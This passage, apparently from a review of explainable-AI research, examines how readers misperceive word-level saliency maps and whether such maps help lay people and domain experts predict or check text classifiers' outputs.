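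The pattern was different with SHAP scores, where only the right neighbour within the same phrase had a significant effect. It pulled the ratings of pale words towards its own colour and pushed those of moderately coloured words away from it. The researchers think this may be because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on one another. The SHAP experiment also had little more than half as many participants. Both experiments suggest that neighbours affect ratings, but together they don't show how to predict which way a rating will shift. Jacovi and colleagues describe their study as only a proof that such effects exist.

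### Bars and corrected colours

Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies in the study with integrated gradients. One replaces the colours with a bar chart, where the height of each word's bar shows its score. All the bars have the same width, so a long word no longer gets more colour than a short one. The top and bottom of the chart also give readers fixed reference points.

The other remedy keeps the colours but adjusts them to cancel the expected misreading. It uses the statistical model from the first experiment to make two predictions for each word. One is how important the word will seem with its actual length, sentence and other properties. The other is how important a word with the same score would seem in a neutral reference context. The difference is the predicted bias:

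$$b = p_{\text{actual}} - p_{\text{reference}}$$

The program makes a word paler if $b$ is positive and darker if $b$ is negative. Changing one word's colour also changes how the other words rank, so the program goes through the sentence many times in ever smaller steps. In one example, it made "thanks" paler and the dots at the end of the sentence darker. In the examples Schuff and colleagues list, the correction removes 76% to 100% of the bias that the statistical model predicts.

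The 60 participants saw 50 sentences in each of the three displays. The table shows which factors still had a significant effect on their ratings.

| Factor | Ordinary colours | Bars | Corrected colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rank of the word's score in the sentence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How common the word is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Position in the experiment | No | Yes | No |
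| Place in the sentence | No | Yes | No |
| Sentence length | No | No | Yes |
| Sentiment | No | No | Yes |
| Capital letters | No | No | Yes |

The bars removed the effect of word length, which supports the idea that the size of the coloured area had caused it. They did not stop readers from judging words relative to one another, although Schuff and colleagues had expected the fixed reference points to help. Ratings were about 0.4 points lower overall with bars than with ordinary colours.

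Schuff and colleagues count the colour correction as a success too, because ratings no longer changed over the course of the experiment. But the change was not significant with ordinary colours in this study either (p = 0.26), so there may have been no change to correct. Word length still distorted the ratings, though in a different way, and three new effects appeared. A likely reason is that the correction relied on the first experiment, where sentence length affected the ratings. Sentence length had no significant effect on the ordinary map in this study, so adjusting the colours for it could have introduced a bias. Schuff and colleagues suggest that correcting for readers' own opinions would require adapting the colours to each person.

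Readers may not want bars even where bars are more accurate. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) had five medical experts each sort 200 research articles by type of study, such as randomised trials or systematic reviews. The displays showed a model's attention weight for each word of an abstract as background colour, darker or lighter text, or bars. For systematic reviews, the experts rated the helpfulness of the highlighted words at 2.58 out of 5 with background colours and 1.75 with bars. They also reported more mental effort and frustration with bars.

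Carvallo and colleagues asked the experts how helpful the words were but not what importance they inferred from them, so this comparison doesn't show that experts read the colours correctly. It does suggest that a display can be easier to use without being easier to read accurately.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) follows what it calls common practice and colours words a darker red the less certain a language model was about them. Readers can point at a word to see its exact value, and can hide the colour of all words below a threshold they choose. Exact values might also reduce misreading of saliency maps, but this would need testing, since the bars show that a precise display can still leave distortions.

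### Who has been tested

The participants in all five rating experiments were lay people, mostly online workers. No published study appears to have given domain experts the same task. Physicians have the same visual system as everyone else, so a larger coloured area may mislead them too. Their knowledge might make them project less, because they are used to checking evidence, or more, because they have firmer expectations about which words should matter.

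There is little evidence on the role of expertise, and most of it comes from studies of images. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of research on saliency maps, found only one study that examined domain expertise. In that study, more experienced radiologists benefited more from detailed maps than from coarse ones. Less experienced radiologists did better with traditional heatmaps than with maps whose colours had specific meanings. So the best display for lay readers may not be the best for specialists.

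### Why a computed score cannot detect misreading

Suppose a faithful map of a review gives "we" and "terrible" the same score because removing either word lowers the classifier's output by the same amount. A deletion test would confirm both scores, however the researcher displayed them. But "terrible" is longer and strongly negative, so readers may well think the classifier relied on it more.

Colour scaling also affects readers but not the test. Jacovi and colleagues divided all SHAP scores by the largest one, 0.405. If the largest had been 0.81, the same word would have had half the colour saturation, even with the same score and model.

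This also complicates experiments in which people compare attribution methods. If one method tends to give high scores to long words and another to short ones, the display may exaggerate the first method's scores more than the second's. A difference in participants' answers would then come partly from the colours. Showing both methods in the same display does not remove this problem.

Asking readers whether they understood the map is unlikely to reveal a misreading. *Human-centered explainable artificial intelligence for natural language processing* (2024), Schuff's dissertation, reports that a system can be more or less predictable than people think it is. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), an online study with 200 participants, found that people inferred things that the explanations did not contain, especially when the explanations were easy to understand.

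A better test is to ask the intended readers to estimate the importance of individual words, then compare their estimates with the scores, as in the rating experiments. Developers can do this before they have chosen a model or an attribution method, because random scores are enough to show whether a display distorts what people see.

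## Do saliency maps help people, and do automatic scores predict it?

Someone who reads a saliency map correctly may still not be able to use it. They may see that "Friday" has a high score but not know what the classifier will do with the next review that mentions a Friday. Researchers test whether maps are useful by giving people a task and comparing how well they do it with and without the map.

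### Forward simulation and its controls

In forward simulation, people predict a model's output. Someone who understands the model should be able to do this even when the output is wrong. Many outputs are easy to guess from the text alone, so researchers compare the accuracy of people who see an explanation with that of a control group that sees none.

A second control group sees random highlights. Highlighting might make people read more carefully, whatever the colours mean. Random highlights would have the same effect, but they contain no information about the model. If people do better with a real map than with none, but no better than with a random one, the scores in the map did not help them.

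Researchers also have to decide when to show the map. If people are guessing the model's prediction while looking at a map of the words that counted in its favour, a highlighted "dull" reveals that the answer is "negative", so the design tests whether people can read the output off the map. To test whether people have learned something about the model, researchers show maps during a training phase and remove them for the test.

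Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, include equal numbers of right and wrong model predictions, so someone who always guesses the true label scores only 50%. They also require an answer for every text, because otherwise an explanation that covers only a few easy cases would look better than it is.

### Predicting and changing a text classifier's output

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new examples. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new examples again. In the counterfactual test, they saw a text, the model's output for it and an altered version of the text. They predicted the output for the altered version, first without and then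 with an explanation of the original output.

LIME was closest to a saliency map because it listed five words with their weights. Anchor gave a rule, for example that the prediction is very likely when a certain word is present. The other explanations were a similar example, a series of edits that reverses the prediction, and a combination of all four. The table shows how much accuracy on movie reviews changed from about 63% before the explanations, with both tests combined.

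| Explanation | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | −8.6 to +10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | −7.7 to +11.1 |
| Similar example | +3.7 | −6.0 to +13.4 |
| Edits that reverse the prediction | −1.9 | −15.2 to +11.3 |
| Combination | +3.8 | −7.3 to +14.9 |

None of these changes is distinguishable from zero, but the intervals are so wide that LIME could have raised accuracy by ten points or lowered it by almost as much. On tabular data, where the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, LIME raised accuracy by a statistically significant 11 points. Weights may be easier to learn from when the same few variables appear in every case.

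One altered review shows how word weights can fail. The model classified a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive, but switched to negative when "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid". LIME had listed all three original words, each with a weight below 0.04, compared with a starting value of 0.91. With weights this small, a reader would have little reason to expect that replacing the three words would reverse the prediction.

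No group repeated the test without explanations, so practice could account for some of the change. Some students also said that during the test they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the examples.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) was designed to make it easier for participants to remember what they had seen. Its 173 online workers did one test review after every two training reviews, and could edit the text and see how the model's output changed. The models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are right only about 60% of the time on this task, so they have few firm expectations to project onto the model.

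For each review, participants first guessed the model's output. They then had three minutes to edit the text so that the model became less confident or changed its prediction, without altering what the review reported about the stay. For example, they could change "My husband and I" to "We", but they could not invent unfriendly staff. They saw highlights after guessing in the 20 training reviews, but not in the 10 test reviews. The table shows the results for BERT, which was correct about 90% of the time.

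| Shown during training | Correct guesses | Predictions reversed in training | Predictions reversed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Word weights from a simpler model | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| The same weights and a list of cue words | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved the guesses. Integrated gradients helped people reverse predictions while the highlights were visible, but the advantage disappeared in the test. It seems to have shown them which words to change in a given review without teaching them much about the model. Participants did pay attention to the highlights. With LIME, for example, 67% of the first words they replaced were among the highest-scoring fifth.

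The last two rows of the table come from a linear model that Arora and colleagues trained to imitate BERT. It gives each word one fixed weight and matched BERT's output on 88% of a separate set of reviews. Highlighting words by these weights may have helped in the test, but the difference from the control group was not significant at the usual 5% level. The improvement was clear when participants also saw a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each class.

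A likely reason is that a saliency map can only score words already in the text, so it can suggest what to delete but not what to add. The list covered all reviews, and about 18% of the insertions in the test contained a word from it.

Unfaithful maps can't fully explain the poor guesses. Arora and colleagues also tested a linear classifier, which computes its output directly from its word weights. Participants who saw these weights guessed correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for those who did not. Those who saw the weights may have understood which words mattered but been unable to add up the effects of a hundred of them.

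### Spotting wrong answers

Most users of an AI system can see its answer, so they need to decide whether to accept it rather than predict it. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) tested how well people make this decision, using questions about short passages from a standard dataset. First, 40 people answered the questions and explained their answers, either in words or by highlighting parts of the passage. Then 136 other people each judged whether eight answers, four of them wrong, were correct. This second group believed that all the answers and explanations came from an AI system.

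The machine-made maps explained answers from a version of BERT. They came from two methods, integrated gradients and conservative LRP, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer. Each map highlighted the 15 highest-scoring words, about as many as people had highlighted.

| Highlights | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| None | 95 of 120 (79%) |
| Integrated gradients | 97 of 120 (81%) |
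| Conservative LRP | 87 of 120 (73%) |
| Made by people | 92 of 128 (72%) |
| Only the answer itself | 86 of 120 (72%) |

The differences were not significant, so there is no sign that any of the maps helped. Across all conditions, including some with written explanations, participants accepted 95% of the correct answers but noticed only 52% of the wrong ones.

One of the wrong answers shows why a map may not help here. The question was what title Genghis Khan received after his death. The passage gives the correct answer, Khagan, but it also says he was posthumously declared founder of the Yuan dynasty, and the model gave that as its answer. The map highlighted "posthumously declared", among other words. If that phrase misled the model, the map was accurate, but a hurried reader could still take the highlight as confirmation that the answer was right.

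Participants rated the human highlights about 1.2 points more helpful on a five-point scale than those from integrated gradients, but did not make more correct judgements with them. Their preference was for plausibility, since the human highlights explained a person's answer and had no connection to anything a model had computed.

People who trusted the AI more tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.38), as did those who were more satisfied with the explanations (−0.25). Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so distrust helped more than it would with an accurate system. Pafla and colleagues suspect that the unconvincing maps from integrated gradients made people check the passage more carefully. Participants took longer with these maps, but the difference in accuracy behind this suspicion could be due to chance.

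They advise designers not to call saliency maps explanations, and suggest that the maps might be more useful for navigating long texts. Their passages had at most 175 words, which people can read in about a minute.

### How many answers an experiment needs

Before we conclude from such results that maps don't help, we should ask whether the experiments could have detected a benefit. Suppose people predict a model correctly 60% of the time without a map and 70% of the time with one. Researchers usually want at most a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and at least an 80% chance (the power) of finding one that exists. For two separate groups, the approximate number of independent answers needed in each is

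$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares of correct answers. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, and 0.84 from the 80% power. The bracket measures how much individual answers vary by chance, and equals 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45. Each group therefore needs 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 350 answers.

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many answers. Telling 60% from 65% takes almost 1,500 answers per group, while telling 60% from 80% takes about 80. Pafla and colleagues had 120 judgements in most groups, so they could easily have missed a ten-point benefit.

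Their 120 judgements also came from only 15 people, but the formula assumes that every answer is independent. A participant who misunderstands the colours may get every answer wrong for that reason, so each wrong answer after the first adds little information. A researcher who asked one person 350 questions would learn almost nothing about anyone else.

Statisticians correct for this with a factor called the design effect:

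$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

In this formula, $m$ is the number of answers per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. If each person gives 20 answers and $\rho$ is 0.2, the factor is 4.8. The experiment then needs about 1,700 answers per group, which means 85 people instead of 18. If $\rho$ were 1, each group would need 350 people, however many questions each person answered. Recruiting so many participants is difficult, which is one reason researchers have tried using language models in their place.

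Repeated texts cause a similar problem. If everyone judges the same eight answers, the result may depend on which eight the researchers picked. Hase and Bansal allowed for both problems by repeatedly drawing random samples of their participants and texts and recalculating the result each time. This is partly why their intervals are so wide. Their 190 answers about LIME and text came from only a handful of students. Asking the same students before and after an explanation helps, because differences between people then largely cancel out.

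Arora and colleagues provide the strongest evidence of the three that maps do not help people predict a text classifier's output. About 25 people per group made 30 guesses each, and the estimated effect of LIME on their guesses was zero, with an interval from −5.5 to +5.4 points. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, at least for that task and that amount of training.

### Do better deletion scores mean better predictions?

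If automatic scores predicted how much a map helps people, researchers could skip most of these experiments. *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) tested whether they do, using two small neural networks. One classified movie reviews, and the other classified messages by whether they came from a newsgroup about Christianity or one about atheism.

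The automatic score was the average drop in the predicted class's probability as a program deleted the 10 highest-ranked words one by one. In the human test, online workers saw a text with the top 10 or 20 words highlighted and guessed the model's output. Five workers judged each text, and the sample included many texts the model had misclassified.

| Words chosen by | Reviews: drop in probability | Reviews: correct guesses | Newsgroups: drop in probability | Newsgroups: correct guesses |
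|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.01 | 52% | 0.01 | 62% |
| LIME, 500 altered texts | 0.21 | 80% | 0.13 | 74% |
| LIME, 5,000 altered texts | 0.24 | 85% | 0.14 | 76% |
| Occlusion | 0.24 | 87% | 0.14 | 74% |
| Gradient | 0.24 | 85% | 0.14 | 79% |

People guessed the model's output much more accurately with these highlights than with random ones, and the gain was largest when the model was wrong. When it had called a positive review negative, 36% of the guesses were correct with ten random words highlighted and 78% with ten words chosen by occlusion. This is consistent with the two earlier experiments because Nguyen's workers saw the highlights while they guessed and could infer the output from the map, whereas Arora and colleagues' participants had to predict it without one.

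The automatic score also separated bad methods from good ones. Nguyen confirmed this by replacing some of the top ten words with random ones. As the number of replaced words rose from zero to eight, the drop in probability shrank from 0.26 to 0.04. Correct guesses fell from 94% to 74% for positive reviews the model had classified correctly, and from 73% to 52% for positive reviews it had misclassified as negative.

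For individual explanations, the score predicted workers' accuracy much less well. Its correlation with the share of workers who guessed correctly was between 0.15 and 0.37 on movie reviews. On newsgroup messages that the model had correctly assigned to its positive class, the correlation was −0.16, so better scores went with slightly worse guesses. On the reviews, a statistical model that combined the score with the classifier's confidence and the type of outcome explained only 13% of the variation in workers' accuracy.

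In one case, the classifier confidently assigned a message from the atheism group to Christianity. The highlighted words included "thank", "mail", "discussions", "seminary" and "question". All were more common in the Christianity group, and deleting only a few changed the prediction, so the explanation scored well. But most of these words don't suggest Christianity to someone who hasn't seen the training data, and the workers guessed atheism.

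### A method that wins one test and loses the other

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) found a larger conflict in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*. They recruited 800 online workers and compared seven saliency methods with a random choice of words, using movie reviews and news articles. The workers saw only the top 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 words, with dots in place of the others, and chose the text's category. Half of the workers saw texts that BERT had classified correctly.

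Each human score in the table is the percentage of these texts whose category most workers recognised, averaged over the five display sizes with more weight on the harder ones. Lu and colleagues took the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores for movie reviews from earlier research.

| Method | Human score, reviews | Human score, news | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
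|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 82.3 | 82.0 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Gradient | 79.5 | 72.9 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Attention, all layers | 78.5 | 76.9 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Attention, last layer | 66.9 | 72.8 | – | – |
| DeepLIFT | 53.5 | 68.1 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Gradient times input | 52.1 | 71.5 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Random | 42.9 | 64.1 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| LIME | 39.0 | 62.9 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

LIME had the best deletion scores but the worst human scores, lower even than randomly chosen words. Lu and colleagues conclude that a method can do well on automatic measures and badly with people.

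That is true in general, but LIME is weak evidence for it. The human and automatic scores come from different studies, so they may describe quite different LIME maps. Lu and colleagues used their software's default settings, and Nguyen's results show that LIME improves with more altered texts. LIME did well with people in Nguyen's experiment. When LIME is excluded, human scores and comprehensiveness rank the methods fairly similarly.

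The number of words shown also affects the result. Lu and colleagues found many texts that workers recognised from a few words but not from more. Workers could tell that one review was negative from its top 5 and top 10 words, which included "problem", but not from its top 20. With integrated gradients, this happened for 28 of the 100 movie reviews. A ranking of methods can therefore change with the number of words shown.

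The other 400 workers saw texts that BERT had got wrong. With the top five words from integrated gradients, they recognised the true category of 50 out of 100 news articles, more than with any other method. In forward simulation these answers would count as failures, because the workers had identified what the article was about and not the category BERT had predicted.

### Three evaluations, three verdicts

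*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared trust, ability and automatic scores in one experiment on images. Its 166 participants had degrees in information or communication technology. Each saw maps from one of three methods for 12 image classes, such as ostriches. For each class, they looked at three photographs with their maps, then estimated how often the classifier was right about that class and predicted which of six further photographs it would classify correctly.

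| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Best value on automatic scores | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

Grad-CAM led to significantly better estimates than LIME and guided backpropagation, and to fewer wrong predictions than LIME. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly among the three methods. Guided backpropagation did best on the automatic scores, although earlier tests found that its maps can stay nearly the same when someone scrambles the model.

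Kares and colleagues also checked whether people gave better estimates for classes whose maps had better scores. With guided backpropagation and LIME, estimates were better for classes that scored better on a deletion test. But with guided backpropagation, estimates were worse for classes that scored better on another measure of faithfulness, and with LIME, they were worse for classes that scored better on a test that adds pixels instead of removing them. These relations rest on only 12 classes, so a few unusual ones could have produced them.

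Grad-CAM was better than the alternatives, but the differences in ability were small. Nobody did the task without maps, so we don't know whether Grad-CAM was better than having no map.

### Setting the correctness of a map

Real saliency methods differ in both appearance and faithfulness. Grad-CAM produces soft coloured areas and guided backpropagation produces fine outlines, so a difference in people's answers could come from how the maps look or from how faithful they are. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by making maps that looked alike and differed only in correctness.

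Two hundred people saw curves that a supposed AI had sorted into two classes. Each curve was a random line of 200 points with a peak or a valley added somewhere along 30 of them. An added peak meant class A, and an added valley meant class B. The random line had its own peaks and valleys of about the same size, so participants could hardly tell which one determined the class without the map.

The fully correct maps highlighted the stretch where the researchers had added the peak or valley. In the others, they shifted the highlight sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with that stretch. Even with a correct map, people had to look at the curve under the highlight to tell its class. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. They could see the map in both phases.

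| Correctness of the map | Participants | Correct predictions | Could name the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Participants whose maps were 70% or 55% correct did significantly worse than those whose maps were fully correct, and not much better than chance. There was no meaningful difference between 70% and 55%. The effect of lowering correctness from 100% to 85% was inconclusive, with an estimated loss of 6.6 points and an interval from a loss of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7.

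The averages don't show how widely participants' scores varied. With fully correct maps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% right, while many others stayed near chance. With maps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 75% right. A less correct map therefore seems to reduce the number of people who work out the rule, instead of making everyone slightly worse.

This split also shows why repeated answers from the same person give less information than independent ones. The 51 participants with correct maps gave 1,020 answers. If the answers had been independent, the participants' scores would have had a standard deviation of about 0.10, but it was 0.24. The 1,020 answers therefore estimated the group's average only about as precisely as 190 independent answers would have, which helps explain why a difference of 6.6 points was inconclusive.

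The experiment is the best evidence so far that faithfulness affects understanding, but we can't apply its percentages to text. A map of a sentence has no single stretch to shift by 15%, and readers have opinions about words that they don't have about random curves. It's also unclear whether the worst maps misled people or just didn't help them, because every participant saw a map.

Anyone who compares methods by automatic scores needs to know how large a difference must be to matter to users. A large loss of correctness hurt people, but Baer and colleagues could not tell whether a loss of 15 percentage points did. Small improvements on a deletion test may make no difference to users.

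### Why ratings and artificial tasks can mislead

People's ratings of an explanation may not show whether it helped them, though ratings are easier to collect than test results. Hase and Bansal had their students rate on a seven-point scale whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". On text, LIME got the highest average rating, 4.8, but raised accuracy by only one percentage point. In the counterfactual test, they found no evidence that students were more often right about texts whose explanations they had rated highly.

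Baer and colleagues found a similar gap. With maps that were only 55% correct, participants predicted little better than chance, but 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With fully correct maps, 59% agreed. Ratings were related to accuracy only when the maps were fully correct, and then mainly among people who predicted well. People who understood little did not reliably notice it, so ratings are least informative when understanding is poor.

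Measuring performance solves this problem only if the task is the right one. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared an artificial task with a real decision. Participants saw photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. In the artificial task, participants knew the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real one, they saw the AI's recommendation and made the decision themselves.

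One type of explanation showed four photographs of meals that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. Neither was a saliency map. In the artificial task, people preferred and trusted the photographs more. In the real task, they preferred and trusted the lists more, but were better at noticing the AI's errors with the photographs. In one error, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which is easy to see when the photographs appear side by side.

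A designer who relied on trust and preference ratings from the real task would therefore have chosen the lists, and users would have missed more errors. With the same ratings from the artificial task, the designer would have chosen the photographs, but only by luck, because those ratings did not predict what people preferred when they had a decision to make.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from attention. People have to study the AI's explanation to predict its decision, but they can judge a meal after only glancing at the recommendation. People tend to avoid mental effort when they can, even in medical diagnosis.

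This objection also applies to forward simulation, because predicting a model's output is an artificial task for almost everyone except people who test models. Baer and colleagues accept that success at this task may not carry over to real decisions, but they regard it as a minimum requirement. If people cannot use a map to predict a simple rule without distractions, the map is unlikely to improve their decisions at work.

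That seems right for a developer who wants to know how a model behaves, but it is less certain for someone who only has to catch errors. A reader who sees that a translation system ignored the word "not" can reject the translation without being able to predict the next one. A fair test for that reader would show people real translations, some with errors, and compare how many errors they catch with and without the map.

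## What does domain expertise add to the evaluation of a saliency map?

Only people who know both languages could take part in such a test. Judging a saliency map can also require specialist knowledge, even when the input looks familiar. Wang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises the bullmastiff, an English breed of guard dog. If a map marks features that all dogs have, someone who knows little about dogs may rate it highly because it marks the dog and not the background. Someone who knows the breed can see that it misses what distinguishes a bullmastiff from other dogs.

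The lay rater's check is useful because a classifier that relies on the background is faulty. But most of the difficulty in naming a breed is in telling breeds apart, and the lay rater can't judge whether the marked features would help with that.

### Knowledge of the field and of the method

A dog breeder could still misread the map. Bullmastiffs have a dark muzzle. Suppose the muzzle in the photograph is black, the map shows nothing there, and the breeder concludes that the classifier ignores it. That conclusion doesn't follow if the map was made with gradient times input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. Many programs store black as zero, so a black pixel scores zero however much the classifier depends on it. Integrated gradients has the same problem when the baseline is a black image. A developer might know this without knowing anything about bullmastiffs.

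An evaluator can therefore lack knowledge of the field or of how the program computed the scores. The breeder can judge whether the marked features are good evidence for the breed, and the developer can explain what a marked or blank area could mean. Even someone with both kinds of knowledge can't tell by looking whether the map is faithful to the model, because a plausible map may not be. But that person would know which features ought to matter and which tests to run.

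Most studies recruit people for only one kind of expertise. Kares and colleagues recruited people with technical degrees, while medical studies recruit clinicians, few of whom are likely to know how an attribution method works. A study of clinicians therefore tests what medical knowledge adds when most participants don't understand the method.

### Trivia experts and novices

Few experiments give experts and novices the same explanations. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) did so in *What can AI do for me?* using Quizbowl, a quiz in which the question appears one word at a time, with the hardest clues first. Players can interrupt at any point to answer, gaining ten points if they are right and losing five if they are wrong, so they have to decide when they know enough to answer.

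Each player had a computer teammate that suggested answers and updated them every four words. The computer looked for the Wikipedia page or earlier quiz question that best matched the words so far. Feng and Boyd-Graber chose this simple system because they could take the explanations directly from its calculation, without having to approximate a neural network. It offered three kinds of help:

- **Guesses.** A list of the ten best answers with their scores.
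- **Evidence.** Extracts from the texts that best supported the top answer.
- **Highlights.** Colour on the words of the question that had matched those texts.

The program switched each kind of explanation on or off at random for every question. Feng and Boyd-Graber recruited 40 experts, who were quiz enthusiasts from an online forum, and 40 novices, who were workers on Mechanical Turk. They analysed 30 of each, after excluding players who had answered very few questions. The experts gave 1,983 answers and the novices 600, all to questions written for the experiment.

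Highlights improved the experts' accuracy more than either of the other aids did, while evidence helped the novices most. Experts gained even more from seeing highlights and evidence together, but novices got no extra benefit from the combination, perhaps because they had too much to read in too little time. Both groups answered earliest with highlights.

For experts, marked words were the most useful of the three explanations. That counts against the broad claim by Sheth and colleagues that word importance is of little to no use to a domain expert, although they had psychiatrists in mind, who are very different from quiz players. A quiz player who sees which clue the computer has matched can often recall the rest.

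Without help, the novices interrupted much later than the experts did. With help, they interrupted at about the same point but were still less accurate. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the computer too much and that experts were better at ignoring its bad suggestions.

One question described an essay whose author refused to pay a poll tax that supported the Mexican-American War. The evidence described Thoreau's refusal in nearly the same words. Three experts who saw this evidence answered correctly before half the question had appeared, while the earliest correct answer without it came after 72% of the question had appeared.

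Experts also overruled the computer when it was right. On another question, it correctly suggested Copernicus, and its evidence mentioned a preface to his book that "was not actually by him". Three experts rejected the suggestion and gave other answers. Feng and Boyd-Graber think the word "not" confused them.

Some of the difference between experts and novices could come from motivation and practice. Experts competed against one another, played for pleasure and answered 66 questions each on average, while novices played alone for pay and usually stopped after the required 20.

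### Physicians and highlighted phrases

Medical coding is a common test for explanations of text. After a hospital stay, a coder reads the clinical notes and assigns standard codes for the patient's diagnoses and treatments. A model can predict these codes, and a program can mark the phrase that most influenced each prediction.

In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) asked a physician to judge explanations for 100 predicted codes. For each code, he saw four short text extracts, chosen by different methods, without knowing which method had chosen each. He selected every extract that adequately explained the code and could mark any of those as highly informative.

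| How the program chose the phrase | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights of the new model | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
| Word weights of a simple linear classifier | 41 | 18 |
| Strongest signals in a network without attention | 36 | 13 |

One of the codes was for systolic heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly. The method that compares words with the code's official description picked a passage that gave the "pulmonary artery systolic pressure" as normal. A lay rater might accept this passage because "systolic" appears in both it and the description. The physician did not, because normal pressure in the artery to the lungs doesn't indicate a weak heart. He marked a passage about "systolic dysfunction", chosen by the linear classifier, as highly informative. The problem is the same as with the bullmastiff,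 because all the candidate passages are about the heart but only some of them support the diagnosis.

The physician's ratings cannot show which phrases the model relied on. Comparing words with the official description did about as well as using the model's attention weights, even though the comparison does not involve the model. The comparison had an advantage, because Mullenbach and colleagues left out cases in which no phrase resembled the description, about 12% of the total. With 100 codes, each count also has a margin of error of about ten, so the order of the top three methods is uncertain.

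Another physician might have chosen differently. In *Multimodal Machine Learning for Automated ICD Coding* (2018), three physicians separately marked the evidence for codes in the same records. The table shows how much any two sets of marks overlapped, where 1 means they were identical.

| Compared with | Physician 1 | Physician 2 | Physician 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician 1, text | – | 0.31 | 0.18 |
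| Physician 2, text | 0.31 | – | 0.35 |
| Physician 3, text | 0.18 | 0.35 | – |
| Model, text | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The physicians' average overlap was only 0.28, and the model overlapped with the third physician slightly more than the first physician did. Some of this disagreement arose because the first physician tended to mark whole sentences while the other two marked keywords, a difference that has little to do with medicine. On tabular data, where there are no sentences to mark, the physicians' overlap was between 0.42 and 0.55.

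A map that overlaps with one expert's marks by 0.2 may therefore be about as good as the task allows. A researcher with marks from only one physician can't know this. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025), a later study of medical coding, treats such comparisons as a way to evaluate plausibility and does not evaluate faithfulness.

Using the highlights may also require experts, regardless of who rates them. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes*, studied a system that predicts codes more accurately than human coders. They concluded that working with it still requires professional coders' expertise, because the highlighted passages were not good enough to support the codes by themselves.

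### Lawyers and automatic metrics

The system that experts prefer may not be the one with the best automatic scores. In *Vichara*, Nair and Anish (2026) had four language models predict the outcomes of appeals in Indian courts and explain their predictions in writing, with fixed sections for the facts, legal issues, applicable law, reasoning and conclusion. The question of who can judge these written explanations also applies to saliency maps.

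Three practising advocates with seven to eight years of experience read the case documents and rated 25 explanations from each model. They scored clarity, usefulness to a lawyer, and linking (how well the explanation connects the facts to the predicted outcome) from 1 to 5. Their agreement was between 0.63 and 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Nair and Anish also computed automatic metrics that compare each explanation with one that legal experts wrote for the same case. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, BLEU counts shared sequences of words, and BERTScore compares the meanings of words as a language model represents them. The table shows these metrics for the larger of the two datasets.

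| Model | Clarity | Linking | Usefulness | ROUGE-1 | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4.57 | 4.96 | 4.37 | 38.60 | 3.24 | 82.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.11 | 4.44 | 3.85 | 35.75 | 2.74 | 82.90 |
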